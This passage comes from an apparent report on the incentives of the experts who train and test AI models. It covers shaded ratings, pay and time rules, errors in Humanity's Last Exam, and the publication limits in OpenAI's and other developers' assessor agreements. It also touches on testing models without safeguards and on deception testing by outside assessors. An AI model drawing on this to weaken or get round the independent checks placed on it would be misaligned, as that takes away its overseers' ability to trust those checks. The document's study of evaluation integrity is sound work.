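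The loss of detail harms the manager more than the lean itself. With a lean of 0.1, her typical error would be 0.1 if she accepted the tester's figure, compared with 0.18 when she interprets a two-word report. The tester would be better off too. But the manager would have to commit in advance to accepting the figure, because once she heard "0.4" she would want to correct it to 0.5. A developer could come close to such a commitment by announcing beforehand what it will do about a fault at each level of severity, and then doing it.

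The ranges are also unequal. If a tester prefers low ratings, her "low" covers 70% of the scale and her "high" only 30%, so her warnings are much more informative than her reassurances.

Two is only the maximum. As Dean notes, there is always another stable outcome in which the listener ignores the adviser and the adviser, knowing this, says nothing meaningful. The underlying theorem has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) replaced incorrect statements in the original proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

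### Advisers who want a good reputation

A tester who does not care how any particular fault is rated may still shade her report because she wants the client to think well of her.

In the simplest case, an expert shades a report to agree with the boss. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that when firms judge performance subjectively, workers have a reason to conform to their supervisors' opinions. Expert contractors are in roughly this position, since their reviewers often have little to compare the work with except their own opinions. A doctor who thinks a chatbot should suggest diagnoses, but guesses that her reviewer disagrees, has a reason to write the rubric he would have written. If she does, the developer doesn't get her independent opinion.

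Prendergast concluded that firms may do better without incentive pay because such pay makes conformity worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argued instead that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Both can be right about different firms, and the question for AI training is whether anyone writes such contracts.

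A tester who wants to look competent can have reason to shade her report even if no supervisor reviews it. Suppose a manager is 80% sure that a safeguard works, and a tester whose tests are right 70% of the time finds that it fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the safeguard works is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%. If she wants to be proved right, she does best to report that it works. She would report the same if the safeguard had passed, so a manager who understands her incentive learns nothing from her report. An honest report would have cut the manager's confidence to 63%, which might well justify another test. In this example, only a tester who is right more than 80% of the time would gain by contradicting the manager, so the surer the manager is, the fewer testers will disagree.

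In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen reached a similar conclusion in a more general model. An expert who wants to seem accurate typically doesn't report exactly what she observed, and listeners can believe only part of what she says. Their earlier *Professional Advice* (1999) found that such an expert can credibly convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength. A client could believe her when she says a model is more dangerous than expected, but not when she says how much more.

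Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found that even an adviser who wants exactly what her listener wants may lie. The listener suspects that she might be biased, and she needs his trust for him to heed her later advice. His model also applies to red teaming. Suppose that half of all testers are alarmists who call every fault severe. The other half honestly report what their tests indicate, which is right 75% of the time. Half of all faults are severe. The manager can't tell the two kinds of tester apart at first, but eventually learns how serious each fault was.

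| The tester's report | What the fault turned out to be | Chance that she is honest (50% before the report) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Severe | 43% |
| Severe | Minor | 20% |
| Minor | Either | 100% |

An honest tester loses credibility for reporting a severe fault even when she turns out to be right, because alarmists make that report more often than honest testers do. If she cares enough about future influence, she will call the fault minor. Morris showed that when later decisions matter much more than the present one, the listener learns nothing from the adviser. The adviser may shade her report without any interest in money, although Morris also mentions the hope of being rehired as a motive.

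Outside testers can also face pressure to exaggerate faults. If the public suspects that they are too friendly to the company, an honest tester gains credibility by sounding harsh. The same person could then have a reason to play down a fault to the developer and exaggerate it in public.

Morris found that an adviser's concern for reputation can do good or harm overall, because it also restrains alarmists and helps the manager spot them. In his two-period model, advisers are certain to convey no information only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, so routine ratings are more worrying than findings on which lives depend. When advisers might be biased in either direction, he found that they can report honestly if there are only two possible answers, but on a finer scale their reports cluster in the middle. Contractors who fear seeming too harsh or too lenient might likewise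 choose ratings near the middle of a seven-point scale.

Some experts instead openly take the unpopular side. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) examines this behavior as the reverse of Morris's result. Career concerns therefore don't always push an expert toward the client's opinion, and harshness alone doesn't show that a report is honest.

### When a second opinion helps

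An obvious remedy for a biased adviser is to ask another one. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second adviser to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both advisers know the truth, and the second hears what the first says.

If both advisers lean in the same direction, asking both is no better for the listener than asking only the less biased one. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the advisers want ratings that are too high by 1/40 and 1/9 of the scale. The less biased adviser alone could distinguish four ranges, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the listener's typical error would be 0.09. With both advisers, Krishna and Morgan describe a stable outcome that also has four ranges, but the top one covers almost two-thirds of the scale and the typical error rises to 0.16. Better outcomes may exist with both advisers, but none beats asking the less biased one alone.

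If the advisers lean in opposite directions, the listener gains from asking both unless both are extremists. Together, the two advisers can reveal the exact truth over part of the scale, though never all of it, even when neither would reveal anything alone. Order matters too, because the second opinion adds nothing if it comes from an extremist.

These results depend on advisers who observe the truth perfectly. In *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, Lu (2017) looked for outcomes that survive slight errors in what the advisers observe. In those outcomes, advisers still reveal only part of what they know, but those with small, opposite biases remain the best to consult.

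A developer could act on this by giving the same fault to a security researcher who hopes to publish an alarming discovery and a consultant who hopes for another contract. Recruiting two consultants would be less useful. Two experts with the same motive can still catch each other's honest mistakes, which Krishna and Morgan's model leaves out, but they won't correct their shared bias. Krishna and Morgan also point out that the listener surely gains from a second adviser if neither adviser knows about the other. A developer can easily arrange that by not telling testers who else is looking at a fault.

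### Leaning without knowing it

Any adviser in these models who shades a report does so knowingly. A real tester may favor her client while believing everything she writes. After several friendly months with a company's staff, she may sincerely judge a fault less serious than she would in a rival's product.

The remedy depends on whether the shading is deliberate. A penalty for false reports may deter someone who knows that her report is false, but not a tester who thinks she is being honest. Paying that tester for accuracy might make her work harder without removing the bias. If she is asked to declare her conflicts of interest, she will answer sincerely, but her answer may be useless.

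In one respect, though, an unconscious lean is easier to handle. If a tester unknowingly rates every risk 0.1 too low, a manager who knows this can correct the ratings by adding 0.1. The tester won't respond by going lower still, because she doesn't know her ratings are off. Crawford and Sobel's result, that a report can convey only a few broad ranges, therefore doesn't apply to her. But the manager has to know the size of the lean, which is likely to differ between people and between faults. If testers' leans range from 0 to 0.2 and average 0.1, adding 0.1 corrects the average but leaves individual ratings wrong by as much as 0.1.

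Blinding helps prevent both deliberate and unintentional bias. In OpenAI's blind comparison of GPT-5 with o3, for example, testers couldn't easily favor the newer model. Blinding doesn't help when a tester has only one model to examine and knows who made it.

### Which of these models fit the experts

An expert can exaggerate usefully only if she knows how the developer will use her report, and many contractors don't. The content marketer called Katya never learned whose model she was training or whether her ratings would be averaged. A rubric writer knows that a bigger penalty discourages an answer more, but even a sincere expert can badly misjudge what her weights will do, as in the example of the man with chest pain. Contractors therefore seem more likely to guess what the reviewer wants than to steer a model toward their own opinions. Red teamers know more, since they rate faults for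 staff who decide what to fix, so models of cheap talk describe them better.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the person receiving the report knows exactly how biased the expert is and allows for it. A developer knows that its testers may want to be invited back, but it probably doesn't know how much they want this or what else they might gain. OpenAI asked applicants to its red-teaming network to have no conflicts of interest, but an applicant's assurance is itself cheap talk unless someone checks it. The public knows even less when a system card gives only the number of testers and their fields.

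In training, often nobody allows for shading. The formula that fits a reward model to contractors' rankings treats each choice as a sincere preference. A shaded rating that gets past the reviewers therefore counts in full, whereas a suspicious manager would have discounted it. The theory is too optimistic about contractors on this point.

Morris's argument applies only to what he calls "soft" information, an expert's judgment that nobody can verify afterwards. If an adviser can prove what she observed, concern for her reputation keeps her honest. A red teamer's report contains both kinds of information. Staff can rerun her prompt and see whether the model gives the same kind of answer, so she would gain little by inventing a successful attack. But her rating of the answer as "medium" or "high" is soft, and so is an expert's opinion of how much the model would help a beginner in a laboratory.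 Contractors' work also contains both kinds, because a reviewer can look up a drug dose but not the proper penalty for overconfidence.

Even when staff can check a tester's claims, she can still withhold findings. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can't lie but can withhold information, and a red teamer's list of successful attacks resembles the second kind. In principle, a manager who knows that a tester has found something can treat her silence as bad news. But here the manager doesn't know whether she found anything, because a report with no serious findings looks the same whether she searched hard and found none, gave up early, or left one out. The developer could test for this by planting a fault in the model and counting how many testers report it, but testers who suspected a plant would have a reason to report that fault and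 withhold another.

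## How pay and task rules affect what contractors write

When contractors write something they don't believe, the most likely reasons are the job's pay, its time limit, who can end it, and what counts as finished work. Contractors rarely face anything as subtle as a planted fault.

Much of what outsiders know about these terms comes from contractors who spoke or wrote publicly. Longreads (2026) excerpted an essay by the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whom four platforms hired and fired on seven projects between February and April 2026. It also recommended a March 2026 feature in The Verge, for which Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, including Katya, the former content marketer. Contractors with a grievance are more likely to speak publicly, so these accounts are better evidence of what the rules are than of how many contractors they harm.

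### What the work pays

Advertised rates differ by a factor of 100.

| Work | Hourly pay | Company | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual experts | from $10 | Mercor | Fortune (2026) |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta | $21, later $16 | Mercor | Dzieza |
| Video editing | up to $45 | Mercor | Mint |
| Poetry | up to $150 | Mercor | Mint |
| Dermatology | up to $250 | Mercor | Mint |
| Start-up chief executives and venture capital partners | up to $1,000 | Surge AI | Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* |

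Most of these rates are maximums from job advertisements. Mercor's total payments are a better guide to ordinary earnings. If it pays 30,000 contractors $4 million a day, as The Star reported, each earns an average of about $133 a day, or three hours' pay at the video editor's top rate. Most contractors must therefore work short days, earn much less than the top rates, or both.

Some contractors still earn good money. Kozak, the school social worker, earns as much from 20 hours of AI training as from 40 hours at her regular job, according to El Cronista, which also describes a hospital doctor in San Francisco who adds about 10 hours of Mercor work to a week of 50 to 60 hours. Unlike people with no other income, neither has to accept a project with unreasonable rules. Futurism cites 2025 research by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, in which 22% of workers who train AI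 systems said they had experienced homelessness. The union has an interest in publicizing hardship, and the figure may be more representative of poorly paid raters than of dermatologists. But it suggests that many people in this work can't afford to lose next week's pay, and the rules influence these people most.

### Speed

A contractor called Victoria told Bianet that her client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues received no pay for assignments that ran over. A retail expert interviewed by Dzieza saw the target time for her tasks fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

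Suppose a rubric takes five hours to write carefully, the target is three and a half, and the rate is $50 an hour. The contractor gets $175 either way, so she earns $50 an hour if she stops at the target and $35 if she finishes the job properly. She isn't paid for the last hour and a half, when she might look up a doubtful fact or test her weights on a sample answer. The rule rewards speed and lowers hourly pay most for the most conscientious contractors.

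Some contractors meet the time target by working unpaid. One of them, Chris, told Dzieza that he turned off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and worked for free when he ran over. He had seen colleagues admit to an overrun and disappear from the project the next day. His unpaid work protected the quality of the data but made the time records inaccurate. If enough people do the same, the software records a five-hour task as taking three and a half hours, and managers have no reason to allow more time.

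Mercor requires this software, it says, to make sure that people work during the hours they bill and don't use AI to do the job. The program on Chris's computer recorded everything he did there and sent him a message if he stopped typing for a few minutes, and the company could deduct time the program classed as unproductive. A lawyer who spends ten minutes thinking about a hard case without typing would look idle, unlike a colleague who types the first thing that comes to mind.

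Pay rules can also exclude training and time spent waiting for tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British trainer on $15 an hour who did 36 hours of paid work in three months and 12 hours of unpaid training. That comes to $11.25 an hour, which was below the national minimum wage. Leaving training unpaid gives people a reason to skim the guidelines. Victoria couldn't bill the time she spent refreshing her screen in the hope of a task. The number of people on her project had tripled, others claimed new tasks within seconds, and she went from 20 paid hours a week to three in her last two weeks. Katya described the same competition for tasks at Mercor. When tasks go to whoever clicks first, a question about a child's seizures may go to the fastest doctor on the project instead of the pediatric neurologist.

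None of these accounts include a measure of the quality of the work, so we can't tell from them how much worse rushed rubrics are. Wen and colleagues' experiment with hurried raters suggests that rushing may lower quality, but giving raters more time didn't solve the problem by itself.

### Agreement

Contractors on Victoria's project worried that a single badly rated task could get them removed. This worry matters more when they have more to lose. If a contractor earns $1,000 a week, expects eight more weeks of work, and raises her chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points by arguing with a reviewer, the argument costs her $400 on average, more than twice the $175 she earns for the task. She might win, and some reviewers welcome corrections, but she earns nothing extra for being right. Prendergast's "yes men" had a milder form of the same incentive, since annoying a supervisor usually doesn't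 get an employee fired.

The instructions often don't settle such arguments. Lawyers, designers and scientists complained to Dzieza about managers in their twenties who gave contradictory orders. When people on one of Chris's projects asked for guidance, they received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and advice to use their judgment. A contractor who can be fired for poor judgment but doesn't know what the reviewer considers good will probably copy whatever passed last time. The resulting rubrics will resemble one another, and a developer could mistake that for agreement within the profession.

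The risk of losing work suddenly adds to the pressure on contractors. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later. On Surge AI's platform, people often learn that the company has dropped them only when their task list is empty, which they call "the dash of death". A consultant for Yandex, the Russian search company, told Bianet that an unexpected email to his team of 30 ended a project he had worked on for two years. In November 2025 Mercor closed the Instagram project, which had about 5,000 workers, and invited them to do the same job for 24% less, a rate below California's minimum wage.

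Mercor's spokeswoman, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. The company told Fowler that it tries to give as much notice as possible. Mercor is right that clients' needs change, and suppliers often get little warning themselves. For example, a developer that finds its model weak in chemistry orders a batch of data, then stops the work to see how the data affected the model. It may come back for organic chemistry only, or not come back.

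Suppliers keep more people on call than they need because it costs them almost nothing. Independent contractors aren't owed overtime, sick pay or unemployment benefits. Several lawsuits accuse Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI of controlling contractors so closely that the law should treat them as employees, and Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle such claims. The surplus of contractors affects data quality because a company with vetted replacements waiting doesn't need to listen to a contractor who thinks the rubric is wrong.

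### Writing for "the client"

Suppliers usually hide the developer's name, as Katya's managers did, and give each project a code name. Contractors who guess who the client is may not tell even their colleagues. Workers on public forums are so anxious about this that they replace the projects' code names with ones they invent.

Keeping the developer's identity secret may make grading more honest, because a contractor who doesn't know whose model she is grading can't favor a company she owns shares in or punish one she blames for a layoff. Developers also have a legitimate reason for the secrecy, since a rival that learned a developer was buying thousands of chemistry questions would know that the developer's model was weak in chemistry.

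Secrecy about the purpose of the work is harder to defend. A good answer about drug doses for a hospital pharmacist is a bad one for a frightened parent, so a doctor who doesn't know which of them will read her answer has to guess at many of her criteria. She also lacks the information to decide whether she wants to take part in the project. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, a worker alleges that he accepted a Mercor project, then found that it consisted of recording himself reading sexually explicit scripts and that he risked losing access to work if he stopped.

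Secrecy also lowers pay for expertise, according to Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the data industry. Contractors who can't disclose their past work can't use it to negotiate higher pay, so they compete on availability, which again favors people who answer at 7 p.m. on a Sunday over those who know the most.

### When a question counts only if a model fails it

On some projects, contractors get credit only for "stumpers", their term for requests that the current model can't handle. The rule makes sense for training because the model learns nothing from questions it always gets right.

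Stumping the model becomes a hard way to earn a living as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 the model found the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to manage one. One of Katya's projects repeated an earlier one, except that she now had to stump the model, in the same time per task and for $8 an hour less.

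Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share with wrong official answers, even if every contractor is diligent and honest. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of the official answers are wrong. If the model answers 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, 95 of those stay in. If its answers to the 50 flawed questions, true or not, never match the official ones, all 50 stay in. The finished set then has 145 questions, and 34% of them have wrong official answers, compared with 5% of the submissions.

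If e is the share of submissions with a wrong official answer and a is the model's accuracy on the sound ones, the share of errors in the finished set is:

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Errors among submissions | Errors in the finished set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 5% | 34% |
| 95% | 5% | 51% |

As models improve, the rule rejects more of the good questions and keeps the flawed ones. A model will occasionally make the same mistake as the expert and match a wrong official answer, which lowers these figures a little. Careful review lowers them more. If reviewers caught three-quarters of the flawed questions, the 34% would fall to 12%.

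The rule also gives contractors who want to cut corners a reason to write ambiguous questions, which pass the test as easily as excellent ones and take much less work.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented use of this rule was to build a test rather than training data. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI asked experts around the world for questions at the limits of academic knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the organizers first put each question to leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organizers and expert reviewers made the final selection. The exam has 2,500 questions, each of which is supposed to have one clear, easily verified answer. Contributors could win prizes, and the paper lists hundreds of them by name, which has some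 value in an academic career.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside specialists to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that don't include images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers (29% by FutureHouse's own figure) and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's reviewers and Ríos both blamed how the organizers chose the questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

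FutureHouse had a product to advertise, and a published paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong. The exam's organizers revised their paper after running their own check, in which experts disagreed with 18% of the official answers in a similar group of questions, and with 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. The two sides' estimates are therefore closer than the headlines suggested. Even at 18%, a model that knew every correct answer would score only about 82% on those questions, unless it had learned to repeat the mistakes.

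Scale AI had offered a bounty for significant errors, to encourage people to look for the less obvious ones, and closed it on March 21, 2025. FutureHouse's findings appeared four months later, so the bounty can't have caught everything. A peer-reviewed version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), came out in Nature in January 2026. In February, *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic revision of the exam, described it as still unclear how much of the difference between models' scores came from ability and how much from faulty questions.

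Screening questions against particular models also distorts comparisons. sweenesm, a forum user whose question the organizers rejected, pointed out that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out after the prize deadline, so the organizers had screened most, if not all, of the questions against other models. A new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would score higher than the models used for screening. sweenesm had also worded the rejected question to make it harder for a language model, and suspected that other contributors had done the same. Such a question may measure a model's ability to handle odd wording more than its knowledge.

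The errors alone don't prove that incentives caused them. Very hard questions are hard to check, because few people are qualified and even they need hours for each one, so there would have been some errors even if the writers had been unpaid and no model had screened the questions. Separating the causes would require auditing a sample of the questions that the organizers discarded because models answered them correctly. If those had far fewer errors, the filter would be largely responsible.

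Training data could contain similar errors that are less likely to be discovered. Outsiders found the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because the organizers published most of the questions. Nobody publishes the questions that contractors write to stump models when the questions are for training a developer's next model. Training on a wrong answer rewards the model for repeating it.

### When the expert asks a chatbot

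Data companies sell verified human expertise, so they all forbid contractors to use AI for the work. Some contractors use it anyway. Mercor's spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught contractors using AI to criticize AI. People who work at data companies told Dzieza that screening out machine-written submissions is a constant battle.

The retail expert whose target had dropped to three and a half hours told him that she turned off the monitoring software, pasted her prompt into ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. The short deadline gave her a reason to do this, and the rule that models must fail gave her the idea.

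Nobody outside the companies can say how common this is. The companies know only about the people they catch, and they have good commercial reasons not to publish that number.

The harm depends on what the chatbot does. The retail expert may still have written a sound answer to her awkward question. A doctor who lets a chatbot draft her rubric and corrects its mistakes might produce one that is just as good, since model-written rubrics did well in Gunjal and colleagues' test. But the developer could have had a model write that draft without paying the doctor.

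The more serious loss is independence. The estimate that 20,000 ratings by 40 experts could be worth about 200 assumed that the experts formed their opinions separately. If they all consult the same chatbot, the data contains something closer to one opinion, which may come from an earlier version of the model in training. Training would then reinforce the model's blind spots, with a doctor's or lawyer's approval. A few chatbot-drafted rubrics are unlikely to cause "model collapse", the gradual decline of models trained on AI-generated data, but they could make the claim of human expertise untrue on the questions where the model most needed correcting.

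### Training a replacement

Many contractors think they are helping to automate their own profession. An Emmy-winning documentary maker told a colleague that the work was like being handed a shovel and told to dig his own grave. A contractor who feels this way could leave out the techniques that make her valuable, or write criteria that reward mediocre work.

There is no good evidence that experts sabotage their work. In the interviews, many contractors express resentment but none admits to sabotage, though they would have good reason not to admit it to a reporter. No study seems to have compared the work of people who fear replacement with that of people who don't.

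Contractors mostly have an incentive not to withhold expertise or write bad rubrics. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist, told the Journal that his quitting wouldn't stop AI. By the same logic, a contractor who wrote a bad rubric would risk his income for almost no effect. Holding back works only if nearly everyone does it. If each of 40 contractors independently had a 90% chance of withholding a trick of the trade, the chance that at least one would reveal it is 1 − 0.9^40, or more than 98%. A single mention might not teach the model much, but the client would then know what to ask the others for.

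Reviewers can't easily tell whether a contractor withheld a criterion from a rubric or forgot it. A developer worried about withholding could ask some experts to write guidance for a junior colleague and compare it with the rubrics their peers wrote for the model. But fatigue, unpaid hours and a wish to please the reviewer would leave the same gaps, and without evidence of sabotage they are the better explanation.

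### Paying for accuracy

Most of these rules reward work that is quick, agreeable or hard for a model. Suppliers can pay for correct work where somebody can establish what is correct. A supplier could hold back part of the fee for a question until a second expert, who hasn't seen the official answer, has solved it independently. In the set in which 34% of the answers were wrong, keeping only the questions on which the two experts agreed would cut the error rate to about 3% if the second expert reached the official answer 80% of the time when it was right and 5% of the time when it was wrong. The supplier would have to pay a second fee for every question and would lose a fifth of the sound ones, probably including some of the best.

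Paying contractors a bonus for agreeing with each other doesn't work for matters of judgment. If two social workers disagree about how a report should describe a struggling parent, the bonus would encourage each to write what they expect the other to write. For that kind of work, a developer should instead pay them to explain their reasons, and keep both versions.

Bounties are cheaper because the company pays only for the errors people find. They would be more useful if they stayed open as long as anyone used the data. They also require giving outsiders, or at least contractors from another supplier, access to the data.

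Before setting a time allowance, a supplier needs to measure accurately how long the task takes. It could pay a few experts for every hour of a trial, including time spent reading instructions, and set the allowance so that most of them finish comfortably. It could also pay for overruns that contractors explain. Some people would work slowly on purpose, but a reviewer can spot-check their explanations, and paying a dermatologist for an unnecessary hour does less harm than a wrong criterion that affects thousands of answers.

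Guaranteed paid notice would lower the cost of disagreeing with a reviewer. If the contractor who expects eight more weeks at $1,000 each were owed four weeks' pay on dismissal, her average cost of arguing would fall from $400 to $200, which is still more than the $175 she gets for the task. Six weeks' pay would lower it to $100, and a contractor who cared about her subject might then decide to argue.

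Suppliers should also tell contractors, before they sign, what the model is for and who will use it. Telling a doctor whether she is writing for patients or pharmacists would reveal almost nothing, and she would no longer have to guess who will act on her answer. Whether to name the client is a harder question, because blinding has some value and developers want to hide their weaknesses from rivals. A supplier could ask contractors which companies they have a stake in or refuse to work for, and assign projects accordingly without naming the client.

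## What red teamers sign, and what depends on their findings

Unlike most contractors, red teamers know whose model they are working on, because they sign an agreement with the developer before they see the model. The agreement governs what they may tell the public. Developers seldom publish these agreements, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with assessors, outside organizations such as SecureBio that test its models before release or review its methods.

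### The clauses OpenAI published

Under the publication clause, a "Supplier", meaning an assessor that works for OpenAI, may use its findings in research, academic publications and teaching if the use isn't commercial and reveals nothing confidential without OpenAI's advance permission. OpenAI must also approve the text in writing before the supplier publishes it or discloses it to anyone.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the published wording doesn't limit the review to those grounds, set a deadline or provide an appeal. An assessor who concluded that a model was unsafe would need OpenAI to approve an unwelcome report. OpenAI may always approve such reports, but outsiders can't check, because a rejected report leaves no public trace.

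Confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and anything the supplier discovers by using them. A model, including any individual version or snapshot, counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the supplier's proposed publication date.

An assessor might test an early version of a model in March, a helpful-only copy in April and the launch candidate in May. If OpenAI releases the launch candidate in June and the assessor wants to publish in July, only the May findings concern a public model. The March and April findings stay confidential, possibly long after the release, because OpenAI will probably never release those versions. Tests without safeguards tend to produce the most alarming results, so OpenAI controls the most alarming findings for longest. This is partly justified, since a detailed account of how a helpful-only model assists with a biological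 weapon could itself be dangerous. OpenAI also sometimes permits publication, as with SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which included results for a copy without safeguards.

A separate confidentiality clause covers whatever the supplier learns about OpenAI's business, products and research, as well as the supplier's own work and the terms of the agreement. It exempts information that is already public, that the supplier already had, or that someone else lawfully provided. An assessor's report is therefore OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the assessor writes it. An assessor who thinks the terms prevented an important disclosure can't quote them as proof. Assessors couldn't have published these excerpts on their own, so OpenAI helped outsiders by publishing them.

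The duty of confidence expires two years after each piece of information is disclosed, rather than two years after the contract ends. Trade secrets are an exception and stay confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. If this clause had covered GPT-4o's testers, someone who learned of a fault in March 2024 could have spoken freely in March 2026, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-5. The disclosure would still have been useful to historians, but too late for most of the people who used the model. The clause is still better than the terms OpenAI described to applicants for its red-teaming network in 2023, when it warned that their work might remain confidential indefinitely.

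It isn't clear who benefits from the two-year limit. The expiry clause refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", while the other two refer to a "Supplier", so the excerpts probably come from at least two kinds of agreement. Under the researcher's version, a person can publish noncommercial results about the publicly released model without asking OpenAI, while a supplier needs written approval even for those. OpenAI didn't say which testers sign which version.

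The researcher's version also permits disclosures that a law or court requires, provided that the researcher tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts don't cover testers who volunteer concerns to a regulator. The full agreements may, and whistleblower laws may protect some testers whatever they signed, but a biologist hired for a few hours' work probably won't hire a lawyer to check either point.

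### Terms at other developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and assessors negotiate most contracts individually and keep them confidential, and sometimes keep the assessor's identity confidential too. Outsiders can therefore compare developers mainly through what assessors disclose about their own arrangements.

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, has disclosed more than most. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the terms of two of its projects and of a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Compared with OpenAI's published clauses, they look like this:

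| Arrangement | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause for suppliers | OpenAI must approve every publication in writing |
| OpenAI's clause for researchers | No approval needed for results from the released model; other confidential material needs approval for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret |
| METR and Redwood Research's 2026 investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the project's scope and terms |
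| METR's 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR didn't need the developers' approval, but left out some context without marking each omission |
| Amodei's September 2026 proposal for assessors at Anthropic | Anthropic could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable |

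The four of these arrangements that involve OpenAI have quite different terms, so OpenAI has no single policy on what testers may say. METR's reputation probably helps it negotiate. Developers gain credibility from its involvement, and it can refuse a project whose terms are too strict. A chemist invited for one afternoon has much less bargaining power.

Less is public about the agreements between developers and government testers. Brundage and colleagues single out the UK's AI Security Institute for publishing a relatively large amount about its methods and findings, but not about the terms on which it gets access. Government institutes don't need developers' fees, which should make their judgments more independent, but they need access to unreleased models, which developers mostly give voluntarily.

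### What a tester stands to lose

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says the purposes of outside assessment include confirming developers' safety claims and adding "robust methodological independence." Both depend on whether the assessor was free to disagree with the developer.

OpenAI says that it offers all its assessors money, free use of its models or both, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rules out bonuses for favorable findings, but assessors still have a conflict of interest if a harsh report could lose them future work. Suppose an assessor earns $100,000 per project whatever it finds, and expects three more projects from the same developer. If a harsh report makes the developer 10 percentage points more likely to drop the assessor, the report costs the assessor $30,000 in expected fees. Brundage and colleagues make the same point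 about audits, and add that an assessor may also worry about continued access.

Refusing the fee doesn't remove the worry about access. An organization that exists to test unreleased models has little to do if nobody lets it test any. It might fear losing a developer's models more than losing the fee, because a charitable foundation could replace the fee but only the developer can supply its models.

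Free use of a model is an especially awkward form of support because the provider can usually withdraw it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 projects that evaluated AI in African settings and three joint exercises by government institutes, looking at who designed each test and who controlled the computing power, funding and model access it needed. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence as the paper defines it. This result follows partly from the definition, which includes being able to repeat a test without anyone's permission. The study shows that these evaluators are in a fragile position, but it does not show that any of them softened a finding.

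Early access can also be valuable in itself. A consultant who tries a legal model in May can have a product ready for its public release in June, and an academic can have a paper ready the same day. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that this problem needs addressing but didn't propose a remedy. The supplier's contract forbids commercial use of the findings, which should stop the most obvious abuses. But a consultant will still remember what the model was good at, and she has a reason to stay on the list of testers for the next one.

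According to Brundage and colleagues, many people with the right skills for this work also hold shares in frontier developers, often because they used to work there. If a former employee holds $500,000 in shares, a finding that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost her $5,000, which may be more than she earns from the test. Few findings would have such an effect, but she may not be able to remove the conflict by selling, because shares in private companies are hard to sell at short notice.

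The field is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI in January 2026. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. Developers are among the most likely next employers for these assessors, so an assessor might be criticizing a team she hopes to join.

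Reputation also gives assessors a reason to be tough, since an assessor that the public caught hiding a serious fault would lose most of the credibility it sells. As in economic models of advisers with a stake in the outcome, the effect depends on whose opinion matters more to the assessor. The developer sees the full report, while the public sees only what survives review, so the developer is usually better placed to notice harshness than the public is to notice leniency.

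### What happened to testers who published criticism

One reply is that assessors have continued to get work after publishing reports that embarrassed developers. OpenAI cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after its review. METR's 2026 experience is more informative, because Charnock and colleagues describe what METR found and what happened next.

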